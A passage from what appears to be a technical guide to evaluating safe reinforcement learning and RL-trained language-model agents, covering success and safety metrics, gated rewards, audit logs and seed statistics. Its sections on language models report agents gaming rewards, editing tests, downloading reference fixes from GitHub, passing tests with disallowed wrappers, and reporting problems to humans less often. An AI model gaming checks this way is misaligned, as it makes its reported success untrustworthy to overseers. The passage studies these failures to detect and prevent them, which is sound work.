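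Joint success can also be tracked during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes that reach the goal and, separately, those that do so without violating any constraint. The slopes of the two counts show how often the agent currently succeeds and how often it succeeds safely. If the first count rises faster than the second, some of the new successes are unsafe. The counts also stay comparable when a change to the environment lengthens the safe route and so alters the return.

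### Cost per attempt and per distance

An agent that does more has more chances to cause harm. In the VLM-Safe-RL experiments, for example, cars with lower safety costs had mostly just moved less. Dividing violations by the amount of activity makes it easier to compare agents that differ in how much they do.

Suppose one delivery robot sets out on 10 of its 100 assigned deliveries and hits someone on 4 of them. Another sets out on all 100 and hits someone on 20. Their violation rates are 4% and 20%, which favours the first robot. Per attempt, the rates are 40% and 20%, which favours the second. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, separates the two factors:

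$$\text{violation rate}=\text{share of episodes with an attempt}\times\text{violation rate per attempt}$$

An attempt counts when the robot engages with an object that belongs to the task. Episodes that are safe only because the robot never made an attempt form a separate category, "vacuous-safe". The violation rate per attempt should appear with the share of episodes that include an attempt, because a robot could lower the rate by attempting only the easiest deliveries.

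When a task has a series of goals, each goal can count as a separate attempt. In one episode that Tomilin and colleagues plotted, an unconstrained agent drove straight through danger zones and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of the zones and reached 31. Scoring the whole episode yes or no would count both agents as succeeding and both as violating safety, since the constrained agent still crossed some zones. The share of goals reached without a violation since the previous goal would distinguish them.

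Collisions per kilometre is a suitable measure for vehicles and delivery robots, but the evaluator should divide total collisions by total distance rather than average the rates of separate trips. If a robot has one collision on a 10-metre trip and none on a 990-metre trip, it has one collision per kilometre, but the average of the two trips' rates is 50 per kilometre. Unnecessary driving can also lower the rate. A robot with two collisions in a kilometre of deliveries can cut its rate from 2 to 0.2 per kilometre by driving another nine kilometres around an empty hall. Counting only the length of the direct route for each completed delivery prevents this.

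Inactivity can still make a robot look safer when safety is measured by cost per time step, which Mani and colleagues report for Safety Gym. Waiting adds steps without adding cost, so a robot that hits one person in 500 steps and then stands still for another 500 halves its cost per step.

None of these ratios replaces the total. If a second robot hits half as many people per kilometre but drives ten times as far, it hits five times as many people in total.

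### Severity and unequal rules

Joint success counts a light brush against a chair the same as a collision that breaks someone's leg, since either makes an episode unsafe. It also falls as designers add rules. A robot that follows each of ten independent rules in 97% of episodes follows all ten in only 74%, even if most of the rules are trivial.

*SafeVLA-Bench* shows that accounting for severity can reverse a safety comparison. Unsafe successes were more common on RoboCasa-365 than on LIBERO, another suite of simulated robot tasks (25.1% against 17.9%). But violations at the top of SafeVLA-Bench's severity scale were more common on LIBERO (7.1% against 4.5%).

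Weighting each violation by its severity would address this, but it would also bring back the problem with penalty weights, since a robot could offset a serious injury by avoiding enough scratches. It is safer to keep joint success as a yes-or-no measure, limit it to rules the designer would not trade for task success, and report severity separately. For the delivery robot, a clean episode might have no contact with a person and no contact above a set force, while brushes against furniture would have their own cost and budget. *MANIGUARD* similarly reports a separate rate for irreversible violations, so a benchmark can have many rules without hiding the most important ones.

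The thresholds still involve judgement, and an evaluator can test how much the results depend on them by scoring the same episodes again with other values. *SafeVLA-Bench* did this with settings between half and two and a half times the default. The new settings changed at least one value in 57 of 90 comparisons, and a different policy came top in 18 of those 57, or nearly a third. The top policy stayed the same in the other 72 comparisons, but in 33 of them the new settings hadn't changed any value.

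Low joint success can also result from rules that conflict with the task. On some tasks in *SafeVLA-Bench*, even the policy with the fewest violations sometimes succeeded unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* notes that this doesn't prove the violations were unavoidable, since all the tested policies may share a weakness. If a planner that knows the rules, as in *NormGym*, finds a safe way to complete the task, they were avoidable.

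## Language models trained on several reward terms

A language model that works as an agent can also succeed unsafely, for example by fixing a bug but deleting a customer's files in the process. In many setups, it can change the test used to judge its success. Evaluators therefore need a success rate, a safety cost and some assurance that the successes are genuine.

### Training on checkable answers

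A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and its policy assigns a probability to each possible next token. On some tasks a program can check the result, by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code. Researchers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. An episode is one complete attempt at a prompt, including any tool calls, such as web searches or shell commands.

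In many current methods the model attempts each prompt several times, and the learner compares the attempts within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its *advantage* $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If one attempt in eight is right and has a reward of 1, while the others have 0, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that the same happens when all eight are right.

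Groups without a single right answer are common on hard tasks, which is one reason engineers add terms to correctness:

- *Format*: a bonus for putting the answer where the grader can find it.
- *Length*: a penalty for responses that run past a set number of tokens.
- *Tool use*: penalties for each tool call, for repeated calls or for calls the software can't read.
- *Grounding*: a bonus if the sources the model retrieved support its answer.

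A model can score higher on any of these reward terms without giving better answers. For instance, it can copy a wrong answer from an irrelevant page and still receive a grounding bonus that is based only on word overlap.

A small format bonus may still distort training, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts at a task are wrong and four earn a bonus of $w$ for correct format, the mean and standard deviation are both $w/2$. The four well-formatted attempts then have an advantage of 1 and the others −1, whatever the value of $w$. When most groups are all wrong, most of the training signal can therefore come from format. In variants that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO, the advantages shrink with $w$.

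### What counts as success and as cost

For language models, the counterpart of a robot's success rate is accuracy on held-out questions, measured with the same grader for every model compared. The grader includes the prompt, the token limit, how the software extracts the answer from the response, and how the model chooses its tokens. These settings can change which model scores higher. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a trained model with 14 billion parameters beat its starting version by 16.7 percentage points when both always chose the most probable token, but scored 23.6 points lower when both reasoned at length before answering.

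The score also depends on the marking rule. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia", exact match gives it 0. The F1 score, which measures word overlap, gives it about 0.33 if the grader ignores articles. An evaluator who records both scores can distinguish factual errors from correct answers in the wrong form.

Safety cost is a count of forbidden actions, such as deleting data without permission or phoning a customer who has asked for no more calls. Engineers can often compute it from the log of the agent's commands. Tampering with tests is also a forbidden action, and it inflates the success rate. If an agent edits a failing test until it passes, an evaluation that relies on that test will record a success with no violation. To prevent this, the grader should run its own copy of the tests from a location the agent can't write to,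 and engineers should count the edit as a violation.

### A search agent whose reward rose as its accuracy fell

Verma's book includes a case in which the training reward was badly misleading. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. When the reward was for correctness alone, the agent stopped improving before it matched a smaller published agent, and it often answered from memory instead of searching. Verma then used a weighted sum of five terms: the F1 score, a grounding bonus, and penalties for the number of tool calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed calls.

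At step 500 the training score was rising, and held-out exact match averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000 the score had reached about 0.50, but exact match had dropped to 19.9%. A later chapter describes the score as holding at 0.50 while exact match fell, though Verma's table of the run gives that value only for step 1,000. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

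Verma's explanation is that the behavioural terms rewarded the agent whether or not its answer was right, and that this reward was easier to obtain than the reward for correctness. The chapter's table gives about one query per question at step 1,000, with grounding at about 88%, although the text describes an agent that searched a lot and produced citations that looked well grounded. These figures fit an agent that kept its penalties low by searching once and then repeated what it found, even when a question needed a second search.

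The training score and the exact-match figure also come from different questions, so overfitting to the training set could explain some of the gap. Logging F1 separately on the training questions would show whether it does.

Whether chance alone could explain the 6.9-point fall depends on the number of test questions. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per benchmark. With six benchmarks of that size and different questions for each checkpoint, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points. With 500 questions per benchmark, that figure would drop to about 2 points.

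### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was to multiply the behavioural terms by a *gate* that depends on correctness:

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B,\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $B$ is the weighted grounding bonus minus the three weighted penalties. The gate $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. These are four invented answers:

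| Answer | $F_1$ | $B$ | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, one search, copied from a source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right, after many repeated searches | 1 | −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Right, one search, supported by a source | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Wrong, after many repeated searches | 0 | −0.6 | −0.60 | 0 |

The plain sum ranks the tidy wrong answer above the untidy right one, and the gate reverses the order. Verma prefers a smooth gate to a yes-or-no one because the learner then still gets some information about behaviour from partly right answers.

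In the first and last rows, the gate removes the penalties as well as the bonus. This does little harm when the penalty is for a wasted search. But if the same gate covered a penalty for deleting a database, an agent that failed its task could delete the database without being penalized. In a later chapter on agents that fill in web forms, Verma therefore keeps the terms for safety, valid format and repeated actions outside the gate, and puts only extras such as efficiency behind it.

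The formula has two other limits. If hardly any answers are even partly right, the gate stays shut and the behavioural terms have no effect, so Verma recommends first training on worked examples or easier questions. If the penalties push $B$ below about −1.08, a better answer can get a lower reward than a worse one, so the designer should cap the penalties.

Verma's comparisons only partly support the gate. A run on F1 alone collapsed at around step 600, with the agent making more and more tool calls. A run with the plain sum did not collapse but did worse than the gated version, so the sum can't fully explain the earlier collapse. A gate fixed at a constant value did worst of the variants that changed the reward's structure. Verma did not finish the tests that removed one behavioural term at a time. The run without grounding ran out of memory at around step 618, and Verma paused the run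 without the tool-call penalty at around step 250.

Verma credits the gated reward with the agent's main scorecard, including 61.1% on the TriviaQA benchmark and 33.3% on Natural Questions. The book gives the same two figures for a run in which the change was a more accurate description of the search tool, so the scorecard may say little about the gate. (In that run held-out accuracy rose strongly while the training score barely moved, so a training score can hide improvement too.)

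These results come from one practitioner's record, with few seeds. Verma calculates that, with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs of each version and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99, and acknowledges that most of the small gains in the record did not meet this standard. Two tests of the best version, each with 500 questions per benchmark, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy, which is larger than the drop in accuracy that led to the gate. The flaw in the plain sum follows from arithmetic alone, but these runs are weak evidence of how much a gate improves accuracy.

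### An audit log for responses

Verma recommends writing one row for each response, much like the reward decomposition log for robots, with these fields:

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| Run, step, sample and data set | Link the row to a checkpoint and an evaluation |
| Hash of the prompt | Find duplicates without storing every prompt |
| Full text of the response | Score it again if the reward code changes |
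| Tool calls and a digest of the results | Find repeated, invalid or missing calls, and check grounding |
| Total reward and each component | See which term raised the total |
| Correctness, F1 and exact match | Measure the task itself |
| Grounded or not, number of queries, redundancy | Describe the behaviour |
| Format errors, parsing errors, cut-off responses | Tell wrong answers from unreadable ones |
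| Versions of the reward code and the parser | Interpret old rows after a change |

An earlier chapter adds a *failure class* to each row, which helps identify repairs that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. On Natural Questions, the agent mostly found the right evidence but gave an imprecise answer, so it needs better answer extraction. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, its searches mostly failed to find the right evidence, so it needs a better search index.

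The list has no column for forbidden actions. A search agent hardly needs one, but an agent with access to a shell does.

Counting tool calls in the software that executes them is safer than recovering them from the transcript. Verma's code had to parse the calls from the transcript because veRL, the training library, passed the reward function only the response text and the reference answer. If a parser misses a malformed call, that call is neither penalized nor logged.

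Full transcripts take up a lot of space, and Verma suggests keeping only a sample during training if necessary. But a sample can miss rare violations. If 20 of 100,000 responses contain a forbidden action and the engineer keeps 1% at random, the sample will most likely contain none of them. The engineer can still keep the numeric columns for every response, since they are small, and the full text of any response that a rule has flagged.

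### Penalising actions and rewarding outcomes

Li and Shi address forbidden actions during training. They consider agents that make phone calls or settle support requests, where a call outside business hours may well speed up a solution. A reward based only on the outcome can't discourage such a call.

In RLVP, a program checks every action against fixed rules, using the state just before the action. If the action breaks a rule, the program attaches a penalty to that action's tokens. If the action meets a pending requirement, such as checking a precondition before making a change, the program attaches a credit. The outcome reward still applies to the whole attempt. The learner normalises the outcome and rule signals separately before combining them.

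Normalising rule scores separately from task success can greatly increase the influence of a rule violation. Suppose each of four attempts receives one rule score, two attempts succeed, and one of the successful ones breaks a rule with a penalty of 0.1. If the learner adds the success and rule scores before normalising, the rewards are 0.9, 1, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.48, and the advantages of the two successful attempts differ by only 0.2. If it normalises the rule scores on their own, their standard deviation is 0.043 and the normalised scores of those two attempts differ by 2.3, so the violation has about as much influence as the outcome. The designer still has to choose how to weight the two signals when combining them.

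Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, in which an agent works with real shell commands inside a container, and penalised destructive commands. These are the means and standard deviations over five seeds for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

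Violations fell by a factor of 5.6 while the agent took about three times as many productive actions, so inactivity doesn't explain the drop. Violations per productive action fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.05. However, the count includes only the kind of violations that training penalised, so it would miss an agent's use of a destructive command outside the rules.

The success rates differ by less than the noise, but the true rates could still differ substantially. With five seeds each, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −12.5 to +7.5 percentage points. The outcome-only agents succeeded 12% of the time, so the penalty could have eliminated nearly all their successes. Li and Shi acknowledge that success was near the floor and that the method still needs a test on a more capable model. On simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, where success was high,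 their full method raised the share of episodes without violations from near zero to almost 100%.

A penalty alone fails because an agent can avoid it by doing nothing, much like the agents in *NormGym* that waited. Even with an outcome reward, if every attempt in a group fails, the penalty is the only signal and can push the model towards inaction. In Li and Shi's tests without an outcome reward, task success fell to zero with every seed. They report this pattern without exact effect sizes because results varied widely for larger models.

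Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments. Designers should penalise specific actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. The outcome reward should remain the main reason to act. Each penalty should come with a credit for the corresponding correct action. The model also has to find that correct action early in training, so they added a few scripted demonstrations. Without the credits and demonstrations, the penalty didn't reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

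Verma also tried separate normalisation, but it failed, with four attempts ending in crashes, memory errors or no learning. Verma attributes this to giving every term the same variance, which left correctness with no more influence than the penalty for repeated searches. Correctness was one of five equal terms in Verma's reward, whereas Li and Shi had two signals and attached the penalties to individual actions. Neither work tests the other's design, so any explanation for the different results is a guess.

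Li and Shi also gave credits for progress. On mathematical proofs, a 4-billion-parameter model that earned a credit for each obligation it removed reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 training rounds, compared with 7.0 for the outcome reward alone. Both versions ended at 100%. On software repair, a similar credit for each hidden test passed had no effect, because no attempt passed any. Like other progress bonuses, these credits can reward loops. A model can earn extra credit by splitting an obligation in two and removing each part, if splitting carries no penalty.

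### Cheating in the training environments

Rules of this kind catch only the violations that somebody thought of in advance. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe what turned up when they kept searching for others. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists and all of them share one reward. Training used 147 environments, many of them programming tasks. Every one to three days, the researchers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions with four kinds of check:

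- impossible records, such as two final results for one session;
- the share of sessions lost to technical errors;
- suspicious commands, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from a public repository;
- unusual scores, including large clusters at one exact value, which often mean that a constant answer earns that score.

For the three best sessions in each environment, they also rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

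During the run, 305 fixes were merged, some of them for broken tasks. The most common fault, found in 60 of the 147 environments, was revealing some form of the reference answer, mostly in feedback or error messages. An agent that reads such a message has broken no rule, so its safety cost is rightly zero, but its success is not a valid measure of skill. The log therefore needs a third field, alongside success and violation, to record whether the success was valid.

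Other agents went looking. In OpenSWE, a set of software repair tasks, the repository's history contained the real fix. After the researchers removed it, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged 0.58, and the rest averaged 0.05. The average over all 66 was thus about 0.24, and nearly nine tenths of it came from sessions that had fetched the solution. (The 0.05 isn't necessarily what the 24 would have scored honestly, since they may have had easier or harder tasks.)

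Some submissions passed the tests without meeting the task's requirements. One agent had to build a database server in Rust, but its program only started a server written in Python. A sandbox should have blocked this, but it failed to start, and the grader continued without it. Another agent's C compiler passed the code to an existing compiler. The tests measured what each program did, but the tasks also specified how the agent had to build it.

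Zarov and colleagues now keep reference answers outside the sandbox and add hidden tests only for grading. They also compare the agent's tools and input files with a list made at the start. These audits can show that cheating occurred, but not how much of it went undetected. For example, an agent could defeat some of the checks by replacing several system tools at once, although the researchers haven't seen one do it.

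A count of forbidden actions also leaves out what an agent should have done but didn't. In tests of the trained model, agents almost always refused harmful actions, and at least 99% of the engineer agents declined to sign a doctored safety report at every checkpoint. But during training, agents became less likely to report the problem to a human in two of three scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. Li and Shi's advice to penalise only actions would not help here, so an evaluator has to measure reporting separately.

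### Counting the attempts that cheated

An evaluator who has found cheating must still choose how to score it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks, solving 40 honestly, cheating on 30 and failing 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 of 70) if the cheating attempts are excluded. Excluding them overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck.

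The choice of rule matters even more for a measure with a threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the example, tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a difference of a few percentage points in the success rate can change the horizon greatly. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR called none of these figures robust.

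## Reporting the results and checking those of others

METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and the counting rule behind each, so readers can judge how much the treatment of cheating matters. Readers cannot make a similar judgment when a paper reports only a single average return. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many safe reinforcement learning benchmarks compare algorithms on the return and cost of the final policy. This is better than reporting return alone, but it still leaves out task success.

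### The results table

A short table is enough to report the results for the two delivery robots from the 20-metre corridor. Suppose each policy comes from one training run and has completed 200 test episodes, with a cost budget of 0.2 collisions per episode. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 70% (63–76) | 90% (85–93) |
| Collisions per episode (budget 0.2) | 0.1 | 1.5 |
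| Violation rate | 8% (5–13) | 75% (69–80) |
| Joint success | 66% (59–72) | 20% (15–26) |
| Task return, undiscounted | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Shaped return, undiscounted (training diagnostic only) | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Test episodes | 200 | 200 |
| Training runs | 1 | 1 |

The full reward formula belongs directly under the table:

$$r_t = m_t + 10\,g_t - 2\,c_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of metres gained at step $t$, $g_t$ is 1 when the robot delivers its parcel and 0 otherwise, and $c_t$ is the number of collisions.

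Policy B made 180 deliveries, but only 40 without collisions. Policy A made 140, including 132 without collisions. A reader who saw only the two policies' returns would have picked B.

The task return adds nothing here because it is always ten times the success rate. It is worth reporting when the task reward measures degrees of success, for instance when a robot can reach several goals in one episode. The shaped return helps someone who retrains the agent check whether training went the same way. If there are several constraints, each needs its own row and budget. The table should also include a tail average if rare disasters are possible, and a row for collisions during training if a robot learns among people.

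### How far to trust a percentage

The intervals for the three percentages are *Wilson intervals*, which give a range of true rates that fit the observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ episodes:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For 140 successes in 200 episodes, this gives an interval of 63.3% to 75.9%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is almost the same here. But if the robot has no collisions, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 200 episodes without a collision can't prove that the robot never hits anyone. Both formulas assume independent episodes. If the 200 episodes consist of 20 nearly identical trips through each of ten corridors, the true uncertainty is larger.

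By the *rule of three*, after $n$ episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. A policy with violation rate $v$ completes $n$ clean episodes with probability $(1-v)^n$, which falls to 5% when $v$ is about $3/n$. So after 300 clean episodes, the rate could still be 1%. For a fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day, that would mean ten deliveries with a collision every day. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean episodes.

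Mean costs need a different method, because an episode can have more than one collision. A common choice is the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws 200 episodes at random from the 200 in the log, with repeats allowed, computes the mean, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those means form the interval. If 12 of policy A's episodes had one collision and four had two, its interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.15, which is entirely within the budget. That is much better evidence of compliance than a mean just under 0.2. (The bootstrap also fails on a perfectly clean record, since every draw has a mean of zero.)

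### One trained agent or several

These intervals describe two particular agents, which is enough for someone who plans to deploy policy A. But a paper usually claims that one *method* is better than another. That claim is about the agents each method would produce if somebody ran it again, so more test episodes with the same agents can't establish it.

Suppose a method's true success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, around an average of $p$. With $N$ trained agents and $m$ test episodes each, the standard error of the measured average is roughly

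$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 5 percentage points and $p$ at 70%, testing one agent on 200 episodes gives a standard error of 6.0 points. Testing it on 10,000 episodes lowers this only to 5.0 points. Testing ten agents on 20 episodes each, also 200 in total, gives 3.6 points.

Training runs can differ widely even when only the random seed changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for the seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If each group had used a different method, researchers could have mistaken this difference for an effect of the method. However, ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one example doesn't show how often such a difference would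 occur.

In a more recent study of safety, Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents in the MetaDrive simulator with the same effective configuration as their main method. The two sets' catastrophe rates differed by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 percentage points in the easy, medium and hard settings. The method's apparent benefit in the hard setting was 12.2 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 21.8. They conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise, which seems right.

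### Intervals over training runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading a handful of runs can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with two to three hours of play per game. They then drew smaller sets from the 100 runs to imitate what a typical paper would have reported. Papers on this benchmark mostly used three or five runs and compared the median score across games, but comparing medians with reasonable certainty took roughly 50 to 100 runs.

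Since few researchers can do many training runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend statistics that work better with small numbers of runs. Their *stratified bootstrap* resamples whole training runs instead of episodes, separately for each task, and recomputes the overall score each time. In their tests, this gave good confidence intervals with about ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three. They also replace the median with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

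The interquartile mean is a poor choice for safety costs, however. If eight of ten trained agents have a cost of 10 and two have a cost of 200, the mean is 48 but the interquartile mean is 10, because it discards the two high-cost agents, which are the ones that matter. It is better to show every run, for example with the *performance profile* that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for scores, a curve of the share of runs above each value. Applied to cost, it shows how many agents exceeded the budget and by how much.

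Tomilin and colleagues ran a similar check on constrained learning, with 20 seeds for each algorithm on eight tasks. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A reader who saw only those three runs could not tell that they were similar by chance.

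The easy MetaDrive setting shows the same weakness. With three runs per method, the bootstrap interval for the increase in catastrophes ran from 5.3 to 35.3 points, which excludes zero. Yet there are only 20 ways to assign six results to two methods, three to each, so an exact one-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.05. Tetteh and Fleming therefore don't call the increase significant.

### How many training runs

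Researchers can estimate the number of runs before they start. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose it from the risk of statistical errors. The formula that Verma uses for language models gives the runs needed for each of two methods:

$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference that the experiment should detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs. The usual values are $z_\alpha=1.96$, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_\beta=0.84$, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma's figures of 16 runs for a 5-point difference and 99 for a 2-point one come from this formula with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For the 5-point difference, the calculation is $2\times25\times7.84/25\approx16$.

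The standard deviation has to come from separate training runs. Variation between checkpoints of one run, or between batches of test episodes, is a different quantity, and using it gives a meaningless answer. Colas and colleagues also warn that the error rates can be wrong when the data violate the test's assumptions. The data probably violate them when success rates are near 0% or 100%, or when a method occasionally fails to learn at all, so the result is a rough minimum.

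Reducing the variation between runs helps as much as adding runs. In an audit, Verma found that a version of a model with compressed weights varied about a third as much between seeds as the uncompressed one, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to six or seven. Verma also had to retract an earlier claim that compression did not reduce the model's quality, because the audit showed that it rested on a single seed.

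Many research groups lack the resources for 16 runs, let alone 99. They can still publish three, list every result, and say that the experiment could only have detected a large difference. Fixing the random seeds makes a result easier to repeat, but, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the method would do well with other seeds.

### Comparing methods

When success and cost are in separate rows, a comparison is easiest to read as a plot, with mean cost on the horizontal axis, success rate on the vertical axis, and a vertical line at the cost budget. Each trained agent should appear as a small dot, with a larger dot for the method's average, because the average can hide differences between agents. Suppose five of ten agents never move and have no collisions, while the other five always deliver but average 0.3 collisions per episode. The method's average is 50% success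 and 0.15 collisions, which is within a budget of 0.2, but none of the ten agents both delivers and stays within budget.

One method *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both task success and safety cost, and better on at least one. Neither delivery robot dominates the other, since B delivers more and A collides less. Dominance also can't rule out a robot that never moves, since no robot with even one collision can dominate it. A comparison therefore needs a minimum success rate as well as a safety cost budget.

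The ranking of methods can also change with the budget. Tomilin and colleagues trained one algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. Plotting each method at several budgets shows whether one curve stays above the other or the two cross.

Even with a fixed safety budget, the way results are summarized affects which algorithm looks better. In each of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, Tomilin and colleagues counted the algorithm with the highest reward among those within budget as the winner. P3O won eight times but met the budget in only 71% of the combinations, while PPO-Lagrangian won twice but met it in 96%. Someone with a new task and a strict safety limit might well start with PPO-Lagrangian.

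A fair comparison also requires the same treatment for both sides. The VLM-Safe-RL result, for instance, changed direction depending on whether the baseline had matching training settings. Three differences deserve particular attention:

- *Scoring.* On Atari 100k, the method CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, partly because its score used a maximum over evaluations instead of the final performance. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL's published result. Verma's rule is to run the baseline through the same evaluation script and never to copy its score from a leaderboard.
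- *Tuning.* In one block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a setting that limits how far a single update can change the policy. The reward of three algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Papers should state how many configurations they tried for each method, and they should choose among them by the same rule. If researchers tune their own method for success within budget and the baseline for shaped return, the comparison is unfair even with equal numbers of trials.
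- *Choice of measure.* Verma compared several ways to stabilise the training of a language model. One led on validation accuracy at step 40, and another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. Unless researchers name the deciding measure in advance, they can pick whichever one favours their method.

When two methods are tested on the same scenarios, the evaluator should take the difference between their results on each scenario and compute an interval for the average difference. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is cruder and can miss a real difference.

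### When a decision needs one number

A building manager who has to choose one robot needs a rule for deciding between the eight rows of the table. If the cost budget is a firm limit, she can use the same rule as for checkpoints, which here leads to A.

If she is willing to trade collisions against deliveries, she needs an exchange rate. Let a delivery be worth 1 and a collision cost $k$ deliveries. Policy A is then worth $0.7-0.1k$ per episode and policy B is worth $0.9-1.5k$:

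| Cost of a collision, in deliveries | Policy A | Policy B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.695 | 0.825 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 | A |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | A |
| 10 | −0.3 | −14.1 | neither |

The two are equal when $0.2=1.4k$, or $k=1/7$. If a delivery earns $10, policy B is the better choice only if hitting someone costs less than $1.43. Even with a generous allowance for uncertainty in the test results, the break-even cost is between about $0.80 and $2.20. The manager can therefore reject B without knowing the exact cost of a collision.

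The last row of the table shows when policy A is worse than having no robot at all, which the ranking can't show. This happens once a collision counts for more than seven deliveries. That is a much more plausible weight for hitting a person, so the exchange rate matters for deciding whether to use A, not for deciding whether A beats B.

The shaped return also combines task success and safety cost into a single number, but the exchange rate between them is hidden. Its break-even penalty was 2.86 points, or 0.286 of the 10 points for a delivery, which is twice $1/7$. The rate is higher because a successful run also earns ten more points for distance, which were included to help the robot learn and have no value in themselves.

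### Checking a paper that reports only a return

Suppose a paper reports that a delivery robot achieved a mean return of 25.0 and says nothing about success or collisions. A reader can still learn something from it, in this order:

1. Find out which return it is. The paper or its code should show whether the figure comes from training or from separate test episodes, whether it includes shaping, and whether the software discounted, clipped or rescaled the rewards. Without the reward formula, the number says nothing about success or cost, and the check ends here.

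2. Work out the return of a few simple episodes by hand. Under the delivery robot's formula, standing still earns 0, a clean delivery earns 30, and stopping halfway without a collision earns 10. These values show whether 25.0 is impressive.

3. Use the formula to set limits. Distance can add at most 20 points in a 20-metre corridor, so at least 5 of the 25 points must come from deliveries at 10 points each. The success rate is therefore at least 50%. Since no episode can earn more than 30, the robot averages at most 2.5 collisions.

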